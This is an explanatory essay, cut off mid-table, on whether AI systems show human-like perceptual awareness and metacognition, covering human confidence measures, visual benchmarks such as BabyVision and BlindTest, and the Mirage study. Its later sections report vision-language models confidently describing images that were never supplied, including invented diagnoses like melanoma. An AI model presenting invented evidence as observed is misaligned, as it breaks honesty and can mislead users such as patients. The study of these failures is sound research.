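# Whether AI systems have human-like awareness in perception and metacognition

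## What awareness means here and how it is measured in people

When researchers apply the word "awareness" to machines, they now mean a system's ability to take in information about its surroundings or itself, keep it, and use it to guide what it does. This definition doesn't require feeling. A car that slows down because mist has covered its camera is aware of the mist in this sense, but whether the car feels anything is an open question.

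People have a good deal of awareness that they rarely think about. Someone who is handed a blank sheet and asked what the photograph on it shows will say that there is no photograph. People can usually tell whether they saw the neighbour's dog this morning or only pictured it, and they tend to realise when a quiz question is beyond them. A program could answer most questions about photographs correctly without having any of these abilities, so counting right answers doesn't test for them. Psychologists have spent more than a century working out how to test for them in people. According to *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), testing large language models (the programs behind today's chatbots) in a similar way has gained ground only since 2023.

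### Awareness and experience

The most useful distinction here is the one the philosopher Ned Block drew in 1995 between phenomenal and access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is the subjective feeling of being in a state, such as the pain of a toothache. A state is access conscious when its content is available for reasoning, speech and action. For example, a toothache can lead you to complain, skip the ice cream and look up the dentist's number. In healthy adults the two mostly occur together, which is probably why people use one word for both in everyday speech.

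The definition of awareness given above follows Meertens, Lee and Deroy's *Just aware enough* (2026). It is close to Block's access consciousness, but they distinguish the two because access consciousness presupposes a subject to whom the information is available. They want a term that also covers systems with no obvious subject, such as a swarm of firefighting drones that may, as a whole, register that the fire has moved and rearrange itself in response. They also want to avoid the disputes about consciousness in machines and animals that calling a machine "access conscious" would raise, since those disputes won't end soon.

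On a loose enough reading of this definition, even a thermostat takes up, keeps and uses information, so calling a system aware conveys very little until somebody adds of what, how reliably and under which conditions. Meertens and colleagues accept this. They treat awareness as a matter of degree and would record it in an awareness profile, a set of separate graded scores instead of a single verdict. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a system has to represent and reason about its own states, its capabilities and its environment, which a thermostat clearly doesn't do. Both definitions hold that awareness shows itself in what a system can do, which is what matters for measurement.

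People in aviation have used the word "awareness" in this purely functional way for decades. Mica Endsley, who formulated the notion of situation awareness in 1988, described it as perceiving the relevant features of the environment, interpreting what they mean and anticipating how they may change. A pilot reads a falling altimeter, understands that the aircraft is descending towards high ground, and foresees that in a minute it will be too low. She can fail at any step, for example by reading the dial correctly but not working out what the number implies. As Meertens and colleagues point out, people in aviation also speak of the situation awareness of a whole crew, and no one takes that as a claim about group experience.

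Awareness can mean a lasting capacity or a temporary state of a system. Meertens and colleagues treat it as a capacity. A capacity is a disposition to succeed across varied occasions, so one impressive answer is weak evidence of it, and testers have to vary the occasions to detect it.

### What people do when they look

According to coherence theory, an influential account, people form a stable representation only of the parts of a scene they attend to, even though they have the impression of taking in the whole scene at once. *Detecting Unidentified Changes* explains why this impression persists. A change in a scene normally produces a flicker or movement that draws attention to it, so people notice most changes. When a blink, an eye movement or a brief blank screen masks that signal, they can miss very large changes.

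This is called change blindness, and it also happens outside the laboratory. *The hazards of perception*, which evaluates a change blindness demonstration for drivers, describes a well-known street experiment by Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin. An experimenter started a conversation with a pedestrian, workmen carried a door between them, and behind the door a second person took the experimenter's place. Half of the pedestrians noticed. People notice conspicuous changes much more often than subtle ones. In an experiment with 80 people in *Differential Effects of Experience and Information Cues on Metacognitive Judgments*, 22.5% noticed a subtle change and 72.5% a salient one. The same participants estimated how likely other people were to notice the change. Those who had noticed it gave much higher estimates than those who had missed it, while the conspicuousness of the change had no significant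 effect of its own. Participants seem to have judged how hard the change was to notice by whether they had noticed it themselves.

People can also judge how well they see something, which is different from judging what it is. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, reanalysed brain scans from an experiment in which pictures appeared very briefly, each followed by a masking pattern. Participants decided whether each picture showed something animate, then rated how visible it had been on a four-point scale. A person can give this rating even with no idea what the picture was, since a rating of 1 means she hardly saw it. In another part of the experiment, participants only imagined pictures and rated how vivid the image was. Activity in the same few brain areas, including the anterior insula and part of the right prefrontal cortex,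 varied with both ratings.

Because of that overlap, a strong mental image and a weak sight may seem alike to the person having them. Reality monitoring is the ability to tell what one perceived from what one generated internally. (Some psychologists use the term only for memories and call judgements about the present moment reality testing, as *The Generative Adversarial Brain* does. Here reality monitoring covers both.) *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) gives the example of imagining whether a couch will fit through a door, which takes everything you have learned about how couches look and turn. Keeping a second copy of that knowledge just for imagining would be very wasteful, and brain imaging evidence indicates that the brain reuses the perceptual system instead. Something then has to mark the couch in the doorway as hypothetical, or you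 would believe that you had already moved it.

According to the psychologist Marcia Johnson's source-monitoring framework, which *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring* summarises for the case of memory, memories carry no label of their origin. People infer the origin from cues. Memories of perceived events tend to have more sensory and contextual detail, while memories of imagined events tend to have more traces of the mental effort of making them up. Neither cue is decisive. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea note that mental images sometimes arise without effort, and that people also direct their attention with effort when they look at real things.

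Dijkstra and Fleming tested how people weigh such cues with a modern version of a 1910 experiment by Mary Cheves West Perky. Perky told people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects there, and all of them mistook the pictures for their own imagination. In the new version, about 270 people imagined a striped pattern while they watched visual noise. On the last trial, the experimenters slowly faded in a real, hard-to-see pattern and then asked whether it had been real or imagined. Each person did this trial only once, because people who suspect that real pictures may appear start looking for them.

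Of the people whose imagined pattern matched the real one, 41% judged the real pattern to be real, compared with 25% of those who had imagined stripes at right angles to it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people discounted whatever matched their intention to imagine, as Perky's result suggests. People who judged a matching pattern to be real also reported more vivid imagery. In a second experiment, 339 people were shown no real pattern, and those who wrongly reported one had also imagined more vividly. Dijkstra and Fleming conclude that imagined and perceived signals add up to one quantity, which people call real when it crosses a threshold. Most people in the first experiment attributed the pattern to imagination, even though a real one was always on the screen. But these patterns were near the limit of visibility, and in daylight the threshold works well enough that few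 people mistake what they imagine for what they see.

### Monitoring and control

Metacognition is monitoring one's own thinking and acting on what the monitoring shows. The developmental psychologist John Flavell brought the term into use in the 1970s, and Thomas Nelson later gave it the structure that most researchers still use. As Li and colleagues describe it, an object level does the thinking, and a meta-level receives information about that thinking (monitoring) and sends instructions back (control). For example, a student is monitoring when she feels unsure of a list of French verbs, and exercising control when she then spends another twenty minutes on it.

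Monitoring is of little use without control. Li and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a subsystem that supervises its operation and reports errors but cannot change what the car does in response. For a system that answers questions, the simplest act of control is abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Writing on AI often uses "metacognition" far more loosely. Liu and colleagues complain that the label frequently covers any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its output, and revision can improve an answer even if the model has no estimate of whether its first attempt was wrong.

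Measuring metacognition requires separating first-order judgements, which are about the world ("That is a cat"), from second-order judgements, which are about first-order ones ("I am probably right that it's a cat"). A person can be good at recognising cats but bad at knowing when she has misidentified one, or the reverse. A good second-order judgement also doesn't have to come from introspection. Someone can lower her confidence because she sees that a photograph is blurred, and an onlooker could judge her likely accuracy in the same way. Privileged access means self-knowledge that depends on internal states and that no one could work out from the input alone. That is a stronger claim, and establishing it takes different experiments.

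### Calibration and sensitivity

Researchers usually start with a list of a person's answers, each marked right or wrong and paired with the person's stated confidence. They can measure two different things from this list. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual share of correct answers. If a person is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are right. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates the person's correct answers from their wrong ones.

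An invented example shows how much they can differ. Systems A and B each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. A states 70% confidence every time, while B states either 95% or 60%.

| System | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| B | 95% | 70 | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| B | 60% | 30 | 10 | 20 | 33% |

The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at each confidence level, weighted by the number of answers at that level. A has a single level and no gap, so its calibration is perfect, with an error of 0. B is overconfident at both levels, by about 0.093 and 0.267, so its error is 0.7 × 0.093 + 0.3 × 0.267, or about 0.145.

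Sensitivity has a separate measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. (Psychologists write AUROC2 when they apply it to confidence, to mark it as second-order.) Chance level is 0.5 and the maximum is 1. Each system has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs. For A, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. For B, 60 × 20 = 1,200 pairs have the right answer at 95% and the wrong one at 60%. Another 800 pairs are ties and count as 400. In the remaining 100, the wrong answer got higher confidence. B's AUROC is therefore 1,600 out of 2,100, or about 0.76.

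So A is perfectly calibrated even though its confidence gives no indication of which answers are wrong. B's confidence gives a fair indication, despite its poor calibration. Suppose a person has time to recheck 30 answers. With B, she can take the 30 low-confidence answers and find 20 of the 30 errors. With A, she can only pick at random and will find about 9. B's calibration is also easy to correct without changing the system. Replacing every "95%" with 86% and every "60%" with 33% nearly eliminates the calibration error on these questions and leaves the AUROC unchanged. Relabelling can't raise A's AUROC, because its confidence contains no information about which answers are wrong. Calibration still matters to a user who has to decide whether 95% is good enough to act on. But it is weaker evidence than AUROC that a system monitors itself, because a system can be well calibrated just by learning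 its average score.

### Correcting for skill: d′, meta-d′ and the M-ratio

AUROC has its own weakness, because it rises when the task gets easier. As Guggenmos (2021) explains in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, people have to guess more often on a hard task, and even someone with flawless insight can't predict which of her guesses will turn out right. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, measured the effect in three large sets of human data and found that AUROC rose by more than two standard deviations on average between the hardest and easiest conditions. So if one system is right 90% of the time and another 60%, the first will tend to have the higher AUROC even if both are equally good at judging their own answers.

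The remedy comes from signal detection theory, a framework for decisions based on noisy evidence. Imagine someone who has to say whether a faint light came on. Sometimes it did and she says yes (a hit); sometimes it didn't and she says yes anyway (a false alarm). Her sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the evidence she gets with the light and the evidence she gets without it, in units of standard deviation. The formula is

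d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means that she can't tell light from no light. Her willingness to say yes is a separate quantity, the criterion c, which is minus half the sum of the same two z-values. A positive c means that she leans towards "no". Someone cautious and someone trigger-happy can have the same d′.

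Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau extended this approach to confidence with a measure called meta-d′. It is the d′ that an observer with ideal metacognition would need to produce confidence ratings that separate right from wrong answers as well as the person's own ratings do. Because meta-d′ and d′ are in the same units, one can divide meta-d′ by the person's actual d′ to get the M-ratio, meta-d′/d′.

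A person with a d′ of 1.5 gets about 77% of answers right in a balanced two-choice task. If her confidence ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.2, her M-ratio is 0.8. A ratio below 1 means that some of the information used for the answers did not reach the confidence ratings, while a ratio of 1 means that all of it did. The ratio can also exceed 1 if the ratings draw on information that the answers did not, as when someone presses the wrong key and immediately realizes it. *Metacognitive insight into cognitive performance in Huntington’s disease gene carriers* suggests that this extra information is about oneself or the task.

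System B would score above 1. If its 100 questions were a balanced two-choice task, 70% correct would correspond to a d′ of about 1.05, and an ideal observer with that d′ would reach an AUROC of only about 0.67. B reached 0.76. That would be remarkable in a person, and an experimenter would want to know where the additional information came from. In a machine, it might come from processing the question again after the answer was fixed.

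The M-ratio mostly works as intended. In Rahnev's comparison of 17 measures, it depended only a little on task difficulty (an average effect of −0.18 standard deviations, against 2.29 for AUROC), though it tended to overcorrect slightly, giving lower scores on easier tasks. Rahnev also tested whether such measures track insight at all. He took real data and altered the confidence ratings in a few per cent of trials, lowering them by one point where the person was right and raising them where the person was wrong. All 17 measures fell. In one dataset, altering 6% of the trials lowered meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.72.

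Its main drawback for work on AI is that the standard method assumes a choice between two options, and Liu and colleagues observe that extending it to free-form answers is not straightforward. AUROC needs only a confidence level for each answer and whether the answer was right. It can therefore be used more widely, provided that the systems being compared are about equally good at the task or the comparison accounts for the difference.

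### How good people are

These tools give considerably different estimates of people's insight from study to study. The broadest estimate comes from Guggenmos, who analysed the Confidence Database, a shared archive that then held 145 experimental datasets. Among participants who completed at least 400 trials and performed clearly above chance, the median M-ratio was about 0.8, so a typical person loses about a fifth of their sensitivity between answering and judging the answer. Individual values varied widely, with 2.4% negative and 4% above 1.5. Guggenmos regards such values as unrealistic and a sign of how unstable the measure is.

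Smaller experiments have produced both lower and higher values. The 33 young adults in *Decision processes underlying effort avoidance and their relationship with metacognition* averaged 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.33. In *Noradrenergic and Dopaminergic modulation of meta-cognition and meta-control*, the estimate for people on a placebo was statistically compatible with 1. Part of this spread is probably real variation between tasks, but much of it may be noise. Rahnev compared the same people's M-ratios on different days, using a scale of agreement where 1 is perfect and anything under 0.5 is poor. Agreement was 0.16 with 50 trials per estimate and 0.42 with 400. A single person's score is therefore a poor benchmark for machines, but a large group's median is usable, and 0.8 is a sensible round figure for simple two-choice tasks.

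Confidence ratings concern something the person has just done. People do worse, or appear to, when they have to report something they were not attending to. In inattentional blindness, observers who are busy with one task fail to report a plainly visible object that they did not expect. In a famous experiment, a woman in a gorilla suit walks through a group of people passing basketballs, and about half of the viewers who are counting passes don't report her. In some other versions, over 80% miss the object.

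In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) ran five experiments with 25,000 participants to test the long-held consensus that these people see nothing of the object. In the first, people judged which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line appeared off to one side. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 28.6% said no. The experimenters then told participants that there had been a line and asked whether it was on the left or the right. Of those who had said no, 63.6% picked the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Their d′ was 0.51, small but reliably above zero. In a later experiment, even people who were confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group.

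To find out why people said no, Nartker and colleagues included a group who were shown no extra object, which earlier work had not done. This let them separate what people saw from how willing they were to report it. In the fifth experiment, 71% of those shown an object said they had noticed something, as did about 7% of those shown nothing. With z(0.71) ≈ 0.55 and z(0.073) ≈ −1.45, that gives a d′ of about 2.0 and a criterion of 0.45, which is a clear bias towards answering "no". Each person contributed only one critical trial, because afterwards they knew to expect an object, and the analysis pools everyone into a single "super subject". It therefore cannot show whether all the non-noticers saw a little or a few of them saw the object quite well. In either case, saying "I noticed nothing" depends partly on a person's threshold for reporting, so it is a poor guide to what they took in. The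 same ambiguity arises when a machine is tested by asking whether it noticed something.

Confidence misleads people in another way when imagination affects what they perceive. In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) had people detect faint striped patterns while imagining the same pattern, a different one, or nothing. People were readier to report a pattern when they were imagining the same one. Someone aware of this tendency could have compensated by being less sure of such reports, but participants' confidence shifted along with their answers, in a first group of 102 people and again in a second group of 111. When asked at the end how imagining had affected them, people in the second group showed some understanding of the effect, but this general insight was unrelated to the insight in their trial-by-trial ratings. People can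 evidently know they are prone to an error without catching it as it happens.

People are often unreliable when they explain why they did something. In a classic study described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked passers-by to pick the best. Shoppers favoured the pair on the far right over the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but they never mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the experimenters suggested that position might have played a part, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little access to the causes of their choices and supply a plausible theory instead, often the same one an observer would offer. They did not claim that people have equally little access to what they are currently attending to or feeling. But a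 fluent and sincere account of one's own reasoning can be an invention. Psychologists stopped accepting such accounts as proof of self-knowledge decades ago, and it would be odd to accept them from a language model.

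## Simple visual tests that people pass easily

People can only judge how well they see something if they see it to some extent, so it makes sense to look at plain vision before metacognition. The systems here are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) cite a score of 92.8% for one such model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on a large set of college-level questions with pictures. They gave the same model puzzles like those in children's activity books, and it got about half wrong.

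### What BabyVision asks

BabyVision has 388 questions, each about a different picture. Chen and colleagues took ideas from textbooks for children under 12 and from developmental tests, searched the internet for similar images, and discarded those that required much reading or cultural knowledge. Two experts had to agree on every answer. Some questions require fine discrimination, such as finding the odd one out among many nearly identical shapes or matching a figure to its shadow. Others involve following a line through a maze or a tangle, counting the blocks in a pile when some are hidden, or continuing a pattern in which a shape rotates.

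Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered the whole set and averaged 94.1%. Each model answered it three times at its highest reasoning setting. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7%, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 34.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 14.2%. All three models now have successors.

| Type of question | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting blocks in a 3D pile | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
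| Connecting the ends of tangled lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Finding a way through a maze | 95% | 30% | 15% |
| Finding identical figures | 80% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Continuing a logical pattern | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| Observing lines that cross | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% |

The widest gap was in counting blocks, but among the four families of questions, Gemini 3 Pro was furthest behind the adults in line-following, by 51 points. In one puzzle, three tangled lines led from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro switched lines at a crossing and swapped two of the bins, though it described the route confidently and in detail in its written reasoning. These abilities are uneven. In the last row of the table, Gemini 3 Pro did well, but eight of the twelve models in the main comparison scored zero.

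The comparison with children, which gives the paper its title, is the weaker part of the evidence. Groups of 20 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, all from one school, answered a short, 20-question version of the test during a 45-minute class. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, three-year-olds scored about 40%, Gemini 3 Pro about 45%, six-year-olds about 65% and twelve-year-olds about 88%. Each question is worth five percentage points, so the model's lead over the three-year-olds is one question. Three-year-olds may also lose points for reasons unrelated to sight, such as misunderstanding the instructions or getting bored.

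### Circles and crossing lines in 2024

In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) introduced BlindTest, a test made of little more than lines, circles and squares. Its questions included how many times two lines cross, whether two circles overlap, and which letter in a word has a red ring around it. Four leading models of the time averaged 58% accuracy, compared with 24% for random guessing. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 78%. GPT-4o scored 42% on counting line crossings, a task with three possible answers.

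All four models could usually count five overlapping circles, but with six, accuracy fell to almost zero for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted a picture with more than five circles, it answered "five" 99.7% of the time. It seems to have recognised the Olympic logo, which has five interlocking circles, instead of counting. The models also counted the rows and columns of an empty grid correctly only 34% of the time, but accuracy nearly doubled when each cell contained a word, as cells in real tables usually do.

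To check whether the models had misunderstood the questions or couldn't count that high, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues moved the shapes apart. Both Claude models then counted the circles with at least 96% accuracy. Putting three spaces between letters likewise raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy to 95% on the ringed-letter task. So the models understood the tasks but had failed because the shapes and letters were too close together.

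### How an image reaches the language model

Crowding matters because of how these models process images. Usually, a neural network called the encoder divides the image into small squares, or patches, and turns them into lists of numbers describing their contents. A much smaller component, the projection layer, converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the converted lists, called image tokens, in a sequence along with the question's tokens, and writes its answer.

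A token can hold a lot of information, but there are far fewer tokens than pixels. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues report that GPT-4o's high-resolution mode used 85 tokens for an image plus 170 for every tile of 512 by 512 pixels, or roughly one token per 39-by-39-pixel area. In the smallest BlindTest images, the gap between two circles could be about three pixels wide. The tokens preserve that gap only if the encoder learned to record such small details, and encoders learn mostly from natural photographs, where a three-pixel gap seldom matters.

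Models may also do poorly on these tests because many of them finish encoding the image before the question plays any part. The encoder therefore can't examine the space between the circles more closely when someone asks about it, whereas a person would look again at the right spot. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suspect that this "late fusion" causes much of the difficulty.

### Where the detail gets lost

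If the encoder drops the gap, the rest of the model can't recover it. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested whether this happens by running thousands of pictures of circles and lines through the encoders of two small open models and training linear probes on the results. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that tries to read one fact from a network's internal numbers. On new pictures, the probes were right at least 99.4% of the time, both before and after the projection layer, so the information had reached the language model. But the language model failed to use it, and the complete models got only 33% and 38% on line crossings, where guessing gives 33%, and 73% and 84% on the circles.

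A comparison of two models in the LLaVA-OneVision family also fits this. They have identical encoders but language models of very different sizes, and the one with the larger language model was much better at naming the ringed letter.

The probe had an advantage, though, because it was trained on thousands of labelled examples of a single task, and the full model was not. The result also covers only two small models and two of the simplest tasks. For other details, the problem does seem to lie in the encoder. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), by Shengbang Tong and colleagues, collected pairs of visibly different photographs that CLIP, a widely used encoder, represents in nearly the same way. Chen and colleagues note that models failed to tell such images apart.

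When a probe can detect a gap that the model can't report, the model isn't aware of the gap in the functional sense, at least for the purpose of answering. Inattentional blindness is a partial parallel, because people who deny noticing an object still guess its position above chance. But those people show the information in their own choices, whereas here an outside classifier had to extract it.

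Chen and colleagues offer a broader explanation, which they call the verbalization bottleneck. They argue that models translate what they see into language before reasoning about it, and so lose details that are hard to put into words, such as the exact curve of an outline. The scores fit this explanation, since the models did better on rule-like puzzles than on tangled lines. A training experiment fits it too. Practice on 1,400 similar puzzles raised a small model's overall score from 13.1% to 17.9% but made it slightly worse at following lines.

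The idea that models fail these tests because they must put what they see into words is still a hypothesis. Image tokens are lists of numbers and can carry detail that no sentence would, as the probes showed. Chen and colleagues also tested three image generators that answer by drawing on the picture, which should avoid the need for words. None of them solved any maze or tangled-line puzzle. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because those are different models with their own weaknesses and only exactly correct routes counted. But it doesn't suggest that words are the main obstacle to following lines.

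### Illusions and unnoticed differences

The Olympic-logo mistake matters for any test of whether models see visual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have arrowheads at their ends, pointing outwards on one line and inwards on the other, and people see one line as longer even when they know the lines are equal. A vision-language model was probably trained on many descriptions of this figure and of how people see it, so either answer, that the lines are equal or that one looks longer, may be recited from those texts.

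Researchers can check whether a model is relying on familiarity by showing it a picture that resembles a famous illusion but isn't one. The cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman did this in *The Illusion-Illusion* (2024), using pictures such as circles that look different in size because they are different in size. Many of the models he tested described these as illusions. This is strong evidence that they matched the pictures to something familiar, but only weak evidence about how anything looked to them. A correct answer about the standard illusion therefore shows very little unless the model also gets the altered version right. The models Ullman tested are now two years old, but newer ones need the same control.

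Tests of unnoticed changes also need careful interpretation, because low scores for both people and models wouldn't mean that they fail for the same reason. In change blindness, people miss the flicker that would reveal the change and have to compare the present scene with what they remember of the last one. A model that receives two still pictures gets no flicker either, but it doesn't have to remember, since the tokens of both pictures are available while it answers. When it overlooks a difference, as with Tong's pairs, the cause is more likely to be the encoding or a failure to compare than anything like human change blindness.

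### Is the comparison fair?

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Chaz Firestone distinguishes competence, which is what a system is capable of, from performance, which is what it does under the conditions of a particular test. For example, a pianist who plays badly in thick gloves still knows the piece. Firestone argues that researchers should put people and machines under similar constraints before concluding that one has an ability the other lacks.

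BlindTest compares its models with an expected human score of 100%. That is surely about right for most of the pictures, but some people would miss a three-pixel gap. BabyVision did measure people, which is better, though its questions still need answers in words. To report the odd one out in a large grid, a model probably has to give the row and column. BlindTest showed that models miscount rows and columns, so a model might find the right shape and still lose the point.

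The more serious mismatch is that people can look at the picture as often as they like and trace a line with a finger. Models can do something comparable if they are allowed to write code that crops or enlarges the picture. According to NVIDIA, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that was available by July 2026, scored 85.7% on BabyVision when it could run Python code. That is about 8 points below the adults, whereas the best model in January was 44 points below. If the figure is right, most of the gap has closed within months for a system that can use tools.

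There are reasons to be cautious about this score. It is partner-reported, which presumably means it comes from Moonshot, and several Moonshot employees co-wrote BabyVision. The benchmark's questions have been public since January, and practice on similar puzzles raises scores. The total also doesn't show whether Kimi K3 can now count hidden blocks. A system that can run code can solve a maze with a short program that tries every branch, which shows that it can get through mazes but not that it can follow a line by looking.

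Inspecting an image more doesn't reliably help models. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), published in November, gives models code and image-inspection tools for 161 questions about scientific images. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, although Claude used its tools 3.6 times as often. Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest, at 64%. These questions are much harder than children's puzzles, so the results can't show how far models remain behind people on simple puzzles.

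How the picture is presented also affects accuracy. *Vision language models are blind* found no benefit from common prompting techniques, such as showing worked examples. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) searched for better visual prompts, using four of the BlindTest tasks. In what appear to be its results, listed in Wizwand's *Visual Reasoning on Blind (test)*, accuracy rose from 73% to 90.5% on line crossings but by only two points, to 52.4%, on overlapping shapes. So some of the earlier failures probably reflected how the pictures were presented rather than a lack of ability, but overlapping shapes remained hard even with the new prompts.

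Small models have made mixed progress on BlindTest. In Wizwand's April 2026 table, *Visual Reasoning on VLMsAreBlind*, Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) scored 61.9%, above GPT-4o's 2024 score, while GPT-5 Nano scored 40.2%. Larger models have improved on related tests. On *Blind-Spots-Bench*, a July 2026 collection of tasks meant to expose weaknesses in models, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the older Gemini 2.5 Pro by 21 to 31 points in each of three groups of tasks. But people were still well ahead in Wizwand's May 2026 table, *Vision Reasoning on Tunnel Vision, BabyVision, and TRACER-Bench*, which covers a mixture of three visual tests. People scored 98.3%, GPT-5.2 61.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 56.4%.

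*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested 19 models in June and July. The best were more accurate than the young adults at spotting AI-generated faces, but the young adults were still better calibrated.

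## Questions about images that were never supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading vision-language models questions about images without attaching any. The models usually described the images anyway, although they had the information they needed to notice that there were none, because no image tokens arrived with the questions. Noticing that a picture is missing ought to be easier than counting circles in one.

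The group, based at Stanford University, published its results in March 2026. It calls such a description a mirage if the model expresses no uncertainty and doesn't present the image as hypothetical. The group uses "hallucination" for false details added to an otherwise real task, such as an invented citation in an essay, whereas in a mirage the model invents the evidence it is supposed to examine. The answer may still be correct, since a model that describes a yellow banana in a missing photograph could well be right about the colour.

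### Phantom-0 and the mirage rate

Phantom-0, the group's test, has 200 questions about pictures that don't exist, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, handwriting, birds and satellite views. One question is about the type of fracture visible in an X-ray. The researchers don't tell the model that the image is missing. When a question would also make sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added an instruction to answer from the image.

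GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned a missing image or showed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the percentage of responses that did neither. For example, if 130 of a model's 200 responses did neither, its mirage rate would be 65%.

The tested models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the absent images over 60% of the time on average. When Asadi and colleagues added a type of instruction common in evaluations, telling the model to base its statements on the visual evidence, most models confidently described the absent images 90–100% of the time.

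The descriptions were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and a crowd of exactly 98 people. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro identified a newspaper's language as Spanish at one reasoning setting and Chinese at another.

The rates depend on the judge, since every response it doesn't flag counts as a mirage. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, later gave the same instructions to a weaker judge and compared its verdicts with human labels. The judge caught about 96% of the mirages, but people agreed with only about 48% of its mirage verdicts. Their test used blank and wrong images, and this judge also counts an honest description of a wrong image as a mirage. That mistake can't happen in Phantom-0, so Phantom-0's rates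 are probably more accurate, though still approximate.

### A bias towards disease

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image without supplying any: a skin mole, a heart tracing, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They repeated each request 200 times. The model sometimes answered "normal", which was among the most common single diagnoses, and sometimes gave no diagnosis, but it named a disease more often than it did either. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose upload failed without warning could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis without the model having seen an image.

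The experiment probably exaggerates how often this would happen. Each request stated that there was one attachment, imitating the information some software adds to messages, so the model had false evidence of an image. The request also asked for a "final diagnosis", and people usually photograph a mole because something about it worries them, so a disease may be a reasonable guess about the missing picture, but the model should not report it as something it saw. Ahmed and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that images tend to end up in training data because they show something noteworthy. The experiment also tested only one model. In Phantom-0, when GPT-5 was asked for abnormal findings on a missing chest X-ray, it described a healthy one.

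### Benchmark scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six widely used image and video benchmarks, once with the images and once without. They define the mirage score as accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top.

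On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 456 questions (43.8%) correctly without the images and 61.5% with them. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a mirage score of about 71%. The published counts give the following scores for three of the models on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM (medical questions) and MMMU-Pro (questions from 30 academic subjects).

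| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% |
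| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% |

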